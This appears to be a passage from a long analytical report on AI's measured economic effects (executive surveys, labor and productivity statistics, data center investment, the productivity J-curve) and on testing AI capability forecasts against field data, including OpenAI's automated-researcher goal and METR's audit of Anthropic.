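The table compares this with the usual assumption behind Anthropic's 1.8 points, under which better preparation can partly replace time in the classroom.

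| Speedup in preparation | Gain if preparation can partly replace teaching | Gain if teaching is a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19% | 14% |
| 5 times | 50% | 25% |
| 10 times | 78% | 29% |
| Instant | No limit | 33% |

With a bottleneck, the gain can never exceed 33%, however good the AI becomes. Reaching 33% would require the teacher to spend the saved time teaching more lessons. If the school timetable is fixed, the number of lessons stays the same and the teacher just saves up to 10 hours.

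Anthropic measures how easily tasks can replace one another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of 1 gives the standard result, lower values mean stronger bottlenecks, and higher values mean that workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most. These are the added points of annual productivity growth:

| Assumption | Based on chat | Based on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (elasticity of 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
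| Standard, corrected for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity of 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bottlenecks, corrected for failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy shifting between tasks (elasticity of 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Nobody has measured the right elasticity for most jobs. The table also covers only bottlenecks within an occupation, but they can arise between occupations too. For example, faster programmers don't help a firm much if its lawyers still take as long as before to approve each product.

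Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that partial automation can raise workers' pay until AI takes over the whole job, because the bottlenecks, the tasks AI can't do, become more valuable as the rest of the job gets cheaper.

### What executives report

Executives have so far reported much smaller gains than these calculations suggest are possible. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives chose from five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. On average, 89% said AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and over 90% said it had had no effect on employment.

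To calculate an average, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. This gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. The figure is approximate, and an executive whose firm gained half a percent may well have answered "no impact". Still, it is only about an eighth of the time American workers say they save.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.3% in the United States. They have usually forecast their own sales and employment accurately, but AI has changed quickly, and accuracy about next year's sales is weak evidence that they can predict its effects. The average also depends on a minority of firms, since 60% expected no effect on productivity over that period either.

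Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American finance executives about AI at around the same time. On average, the executives thought it had raised their firm's labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. They also reported how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees. Those answers implied smaller gains, of about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

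Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably exists because better work takes time to turn into revenue and customers haven't yet paid for improvements in quality. The executives may also have overestimated the gains, as METR's developers did. Even the lower figures could overstate the national effect. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival raises its own revenue per employee, but the country may produce no more than before. This matters because the firms with the largest gains most often used AI to develop products and reach customers, rather than only to cut costs.

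The pattern is similar for profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. The 37% is much higher than the roughly one in nine firms that reported a productivity effect to Yotzov and colleagues, probably because McKinsey surveys more enthusiastic adopters (88% of organizations in its 2025 survey used AI). Even with a flat share, gains could be growing at the companies that already benefit.

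Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. If every accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, competition may force them to cut prices. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and the firms' profits might not change.

### Pay, hours and jobs

If AI makes workers more productive, it should eventually affect their pay, their hours or the number of jobs. Denmark is a good place to check because its government keeps detailed records of every worker's earnings. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked these records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including programmers, teachers and accountants. Users of AI chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time on average, but by 2024 the chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

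The study is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weaker evidence about 2026, because coding agents came into daily use only after the data ended. Wages also adjust slowly, especially where unions and employers negotiate them years in advance.

Other studies have found effects in parts of the labor market. Using American payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16% relative to other workers. Teutloff and colleagues found the same year that ChatGPT had cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, while demand for freelance machine learning programmers had risen by 24%. These results are compatible with a small overall effect, because young people in highly exposed occupations and freelance translators are a small part of the workforce.

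A 2026 review by Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effects on the labor market so far were small and mixed, with some sign of an effect on people early in their careers. That fits what executives expect. British firms that expect AI to reduce their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which affects new graduates first. The American finance executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

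### The national statistics

US labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the full year was 2.1%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

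Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks AI is part of the reason US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 compared with the previous decade. In February 2026 he argued that the United States might be moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" in which the investment pays off, according to Dagens' *Why your boss loves AI — but you don’t see the payoff*.

Revised figures have weakened that argument. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth therefore peaked in 2024, while the use of AI at work has kept rising. Other influences may have hidden a growing contribution from AI, but the acceleration did not begin when Brynjolfsson's account suggests it should have. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the improvement mostly reflects changes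 that began before generative AI spread.

Several other factors could explain the rise in productivity. The pandemic pushed firms towards remote work, digital tools and smaller staffs. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* adds that stricter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary employment have removed many workers from jobs with low output per hour. This raises the national average even if the remaining workers produce no more than before.

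The statistics are also too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one executives report. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualized second-quarter productivity growth at 1.4%, and two months later the bureau raised it to 2.1%. That revision changes growth for the full year by nearly 0.2 points, about twice the annual gain that Yotzov and colleagues found. An effect of 1 point a year, as in Anthropic's corrected estimates, would be much easier to detect if it lasted several years.

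Workers may be getting little of whatever gains there are. Labor's share of output in American business fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share has been falling for decades, so AI can't be the main cause. But when profits are a growing share of output, studies of pay tend to miss part of any rise in productivity.

### Building data centers and using AI

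AI can raise a country's output before it makes any user more productive, because building and equipping data centers counts as economic activity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by an amount equal to 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds to foreign rather than American output. After allowing for higher interest rates and other side effects, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

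The boom in AI companies' share prices has also made households richer and more willing to spend. Furman calculates that the buildout and the stock market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6%, a figure that excludes any gains from using AI. He believes those gains are starting to appear, but describes them as small and debatable.

Other estimates look much larger because they do not subtract imports. Furman earlier calculated that data centers and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but he did not subtract imported chips.

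The buildout can also make productivity look better in particular industries. *Something feels weird about this economy* (Smith, 2026) cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who noticed that productivity had improved most in manufacturing, where few people work with chatbots all day. Tedeschi thinks this is probably because manufacturers are producing valuable equipment for data centers. The latest quarter doesn't fit this explanation, since manufacturing productivity grew at an annualized rate of only 0.3% while productivity in business as a whole grew 3.6%. But one quarter is not enough to reject it.

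Companies have also been running their machines and buildings for longer hours, which raises output without any improvement in technology. According to Mint, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded the effect of the investment boom.

A fall in data center construction would help separate the effect of building data centers from the effect of using AI. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. If productivity still grew quickly after that, the growth would more likely come from people using AI than from construction.

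### The productivity J-curve

New technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. A firm that wants to do more with AI than give employees chatbot subscriptions has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and connect AI to its own records. This work is an investment, but national statistics mostly count the hours employees spend on it and not the value of the better-organized firm that results. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point.

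Suppose each of a firm's 100 employees produces one unit of output a year. For two years, six of them stop their usual work to reorganize the firm around AI. Then the six return to their usual work, and each of the 100 employees produces 10% more than before.

| Year | Output that statistics record | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | – |
| First year of reorganization | 94 | −6% |
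| Second year of reorganization | 94 | 0% |
| First year afterwards | 110 | +17% |

Measured productivity falls at first, even though the firm is building something valuable. It then grows by 17%, even though the reorganization made workers only 10% more productive. An economist would underestimate AI's effect by looking only at the first two years and overestimate it by looking only at the jump afterwards.

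Computers are the usual precedent for a delay between a technology's spread and its effect on productivity. Robert Solow remarked in the 1980s that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth then picked up in the 1990s. Long delays do happen, but that doesn't mean every disappointing technology will soon raise productivity. Some economists, notably Robert Gordon, argue that even computers never matched the great inventions before them.

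The J-curve can hide only as much output as firms invest in adopting AI, and most firms don't seem to be investing much. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million, and median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000. That is less than 0.1% of revenue, or about $300 per employee. Small firms spend mostly on subscriptions. The survey may miss a lot of staff time, which is probably the largest cost of reorganizing. Judging by spending, though, a deep J-curve is plausible at large companies rebuilding their operations around AI but much less plausible at the typical firm.

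### Telling a delay from a small effect

The weak results so far could mean either that AI's benefits are delayed or that they will stay small. If they are only delayed, the gains that executives perceive should start to appear in revenue over the next few years. The finance executives expected the productivity gains implied by revenue and headcount to roughly double in 2026, and to exceed 2% in high-skill services and finance. If the 2026 results fall well short and executives move the same forecast to 2027, the case for a small effect will be stronger. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, so they can also check whether fewer firms report no effect.

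If the gains from AI are merely delayed, firms that reorganized early should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that only bought subscriptions. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the firms that adopt AI were already larger and more productive on average. Researchers would have to compare how fast each firm's productivity grew before and after it reorganized, and measure the cost of reorganizing, including staff time. If firms had invested heavily and still saw no productivity gains after several years, a J-curve would no longer be a convincing explanation.

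Growth by industry is another test of whether AI use at work is raising productivity. If it is, growth should pick up most in software, finance and professional services, where people use AI most. Faster growth in construction or computer manufacturing would instead suggest that the data center boom is responsible. British firms in information and communications already report a productivity gain of 0.8% over three years, the largest of any sector.

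It would also help to know what people do with the time they save. Total savings depend on how many people use AI, how much of their work they use it for, and how much it helps with each task. The first two are rising, so output should rise too, unless the savings are imaginary or the time goes into longer breaks, extra drafts and work that nobody needed. Time spent in those ways would not turn into output later unless employers changed what they asked people to do, so a delay would be a poor explanation for the missing output.

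## Using field data to test forecasts of AI capability

A forecast of AI capability predicts what a system could do if asked, while field data (logs, surveys, spending, workplace experiments and economic statistics) record what people have done with it. To test a forecast against field data, researchers have to work out in advance what use should look like if the forecast is right.

### From a claim to an observation

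In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, forecast that computers would read medical scans better than people within about five years, and that radiology would then disappear as a profession. His forecast can illustrate a four-step test:

1. State the claim so that it can fail. Hinton made two claims, one about reading scans and one about jobs.
2. Work out what people should do differently if the claim is true. If hospitals no longer need radiologists, they should stop hiring them.
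3. Choose a date and a source of data before looking at the results. Here that would be 2021 and employment statistics.
4. List other explanations for each possible result. Hospitals might keep hiring because the software reads scans badly, because they order more scans, or because radiologists do other work too.

Hospitals still employ radiologists, so Hinton's claim about their jobs failed. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to* (2026), he gave two reasons. Faster, cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who only interpreted scans. If AI halves the time a scan takes and hospitals order two and a half times as many, they need 25% more radiologist time. Employment was therefore a poor test of whether software can read scans. A better test would compare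 the software's error rate with radiologists' on the same patients.

A forecast can also get the date wrong even when its premises are right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which correctly treated growth in computing as the main source of AI progress. Its central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Because the forecast date may be decades away, each premise needs to be tested separately.

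The second step of the test is the easiest to get wrong. For example, METR (2026) warns that even a three-year time horizon would not show that AI could do someone's job for three years. METR's test tasks are all self-contained and involve no interaction with people, while most human projects that last months require collaboration.

### Four causes of low use

If people use AI less than a forecast implied, the models may be too weak, the price may be too high, computing power may be too scarce, or organizations may be slow to change. Each cause should produce evidence that the others would not.

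| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Weak capability | The work still fails when willing, trained staff have free and unlimited access |
| High price | Use rises soon after a price cut, among customers who could already buy as much as they wanted |
| Short supply | Use rises as soon as new computing capacity opens, with the same model and price |
| Slow organizations | Similar firms with the same model, price and access differ widely, and use keeps growing without a better model |

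Different causes hold back different users. Rising chip rental prices suggest that short supply limits the heaviest users. A shortage can't explain why the median paying firm in Ramp's data spends only $12 per employee a month, since anyone can buy another subscription. Price probably doesn't explain it either. The remaining explanations are that AI isn't capable enough or that organizations are slow to adopt it, and these are harder to tell apart.

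*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for AI autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Their distrust could come from weak AI capability or from their own reluctance. A firm could test this by checking a sample of AI work for serious errors. If these are more common than in its employees' work, the distrust reflects weak capability. If they are less common and the firm still refuses to delegate, its own reluctance is the obstacle.

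OpenAI's research staff are a useful comparison because they face few of the usual barriers to using AI. In October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Compared with $12 a month, this shows how much use can grow when staff want the tools and their employer has plenty of computing. However, researchers at an AI company do work that suits AI unusually well, so the comparison can't show how much an ordinary firm would use under the same conditions.

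### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

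The table includes Todd's own forecasts, some of which he made for a panel called LEAP in August 2025. FrontierMath tests extremely hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
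| Todd | 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Over 3 years too late |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Over a year too late |
| Most forecasters | METR horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 months too late |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | At least 5 months too late |
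| Most forecasters | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment by now | None | None |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that low benchmark scores would rise in a straight line. When models improve steadily, a score may take about as long to double from 2% to 4% as it later takes to double from 10% to 20%.

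His revenue forecast was probably too high. He expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together are heading for about $150 billion. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

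Measured in time, these forecasters made larger errors on capability than on economic effects. Their success on GDP and employment is less impressive than it looks, because "no large effect within 18 months" is an easy forecast to get right. But the absence of a large effect also shows how loosely capability and economic effects are connected. Someone who had known the 2026 mathematics results in advance might well have wrongly predicted a visible effect on GDP.

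How accurate forecasts appear also depends on which ones are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers in an earlier survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the actual figure was 72.6%. Their largest error was 20 points, on a cybersecurity test.

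An anonymous website that grades the best-known public predictions about AI makes forecasters look far too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four wrong ones included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and claims that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five famous claims are a poor sample of forecasts, but they fit the pattern that people overestimated how quickly AI would change jobs.

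### OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

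In a November update subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

A simple way to turn this into a test is to extend the trend. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones in seven months. If the odds keep growing at those rates, the results should be:

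| Date | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, estimated by OpenAI | 23% | 13% |
| October 2026, estimated by OpenAI | 46% | 35% |
| April 2027, if the trend continues | 68% | 62% |
| October 2027, if the trend continues | 84% | 83% |
| March 2028, if the trend continues | 92% | 92% |

Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but the table shows what OpenAI should report next year if it is on track to meet the deadline. If the success rate stayed near 50% through 2027, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI will miss the deadline. Even a 92% rate would not be enough to meet it, because these tasks take a day at most and come from a person who has already decided what needs doing.

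Choosing what to do still seems to be the main thing agents lack. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that this had begun to change with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

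### How OpenAI judged success

In the September report, an AI agent examined work sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if every uncertain task failed, to 62%, if every one succeeded. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI revised its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable.

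OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. The September report noted especially large growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help. If researchers delegated only monitoring and writing serving code, and monitoring rose from a quarter of tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 39% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

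As with Claude's usage logs, the bias can also run the other way if people give a better model harder tasks. This complicates the most detailed criticism of capability forecasts to use OpenAI's data, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's measurements with Epoch AI's capabilities index gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that between June and October the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that extrapolation or *AI 2027* implied.

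Part of the gap comes from how each source measures task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to 10 times faster. Correcting for that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The gap also depends on the required success rate. Agents at OpenAI succeed about half the time on tasks of around two hours, so the 16-minute figure describes only the work they can do reliably. Naam's comparison is good evidence against using METR's horizon to predict reliable work inside a company, but weaker evidence that progress is slowing, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the difficulty of the tasks changed.

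### What an outsider could check

OpenAI could settle much of this by running its October agents on a fixed sample of tasks from March. Outside experts could then grade the results without knowing which agent produced them. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders have to rely on three weaker checks.

One way to test forecasts of AI capability is to give agents a research question that people have already answered but not published. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of this kind by a team led from Princeton University. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them because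 of results from poor or artificial data. When criticized, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and they spent less than half of their budget for calls to AI models.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But outsiders can repeat the test with new papers every few months, and it measures judgment, which OpenAI's success rates mostly leave out.

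Another check is whether public models are improving faster. On Epoch AI's index, the models OpenAI tracks internally have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points. This acceleration is modest given that OpenAI's researchers now run 11 times as much agent work as in May. Delay may partly explain this, since a faster experiment in October can't improve a model released in September.

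The third check is an audit. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes more of it to higher spending and other inputs, and notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

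Even with an audit, outsiders depend on what the company allows the auditor to publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside because it is clear only when unreleased models are included, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

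### A normal technology or a rapid transformation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists behind the two-paper test, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy over decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve within months, but making products reliable and changing how organizations work take longer. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

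The case for rapid transformation depends on AI companies automating their own research. *AI 2027* predicted only gradual improvement in 2025 and 2026. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents would then speed up AI research enough in 2027 to produce AI systems that are still better at research, and AI far beyond human ability would follow by early 2028. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent this, because only AI companies need to change quickly, and they already have.

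These authors have revised their dates several times. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. After METR's review of Anthropic, one of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Such a large change after one report suggests that the new dates may not hold either. thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

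Defenders of the "normal technology" view reply that research has bottlenecks of its own. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing to limit progress too. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted fast improvement were right, but argues that this makes the lack of economic growth or job losses more puzzling. This is a strong objection to anyone who expected large economic effects by 2026, but it carries little weight against *AI 2027*, which placed the transformation later.

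Both sides expect higher benchmark scores, more users and more revenue for AI companies, so these can't settle the dispute. The observations below would help more. The expected results are inferences from each side's arguments, not published forecasts.

| Observation | If AI is a normal technology | If transformation is rapid | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the best public models on Epoch AI's index | Near 14 points a year | Far above 14 and still rising | End of 2027 |
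| Agents' answers to unpublished research questions | Human authors reject most | Human authors accept most | End of 2027 |
| Main ideas behind new models | Mostly from people | Mostly from agents | Each major release |
| Share of work hours that AI assists | Rises from 6% by a point or two a year | Jumps within a year or two of automated research | 2028 to 2029 |
| National productivity growth | Close to its historical range | Far above it | 2029 or later |

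The first three can distinguish the views soonest because they don't depend on how quickly ordinary firms change, but outsiders have the least data on them. If 2027 ends without an automated researcher, that should lower confidence in the rapid view without refuting it, since someone who gave the event a 60% chance also thought there was a 40% chance it wouldn't happen.

### How much two flat months should count

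Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Take the claim that demand for AI is close to saturation, so industry-wide revenue growth will soon slow. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat for two months in the autumn of 2026. Suppose someone initially gives saturation a 20% probability, which is odds of 0.25. The probabilities here are invented to show the method.

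Flat revenue at one company is more likely when the market is saturated, but it also happens in a growing market when a new model disappoints or a rival wins customers. The table is based on the assumption that a given leading company has two flat months in 30% of saturated markets and 15% of growing ones. Total industry revenue rarely stays flat for two months while demand is growing, because customers who switch companies don't change the total much.

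| Evidence over two months | Chance if saturated | Chance if still growing | Belief in saturation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company is flat | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| The industry total is flat | 25% | 2% | 76% |
| One company is flat but the industry total grows | 8% | 13% | 13% |

Flat revenue at OpenAI alone would raise the belief from 20% to 33%, and flat revenue across the industry would raise it to 76%. But Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the autumn of 2026, so that period looks most like the last row, and the belief should fall from 20% to 13%.

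The exact percentages depend on the invented inputs. Someone who thinks flat months are equally common in both kinds of market has no reason to change their mind after seeing one flat company. Counting the two months as separate pieces of evidence would also be a mistake, because if customers disliked a new model in October, the same problem probably held back revenue in November.

Total AI industry revenue could stop growing because customers had enough AI, because companies had no more computing to sell, or because they cut prices as fast as use grew. In a computing shortage, chip rents would stay high and customers would keep hitting usage limits. If price cuts were the cause, the number of tokens sold would keep rising. If token sales, prices and chip rents all stopped rising, the most likely explanation would be that customers had enough AI.
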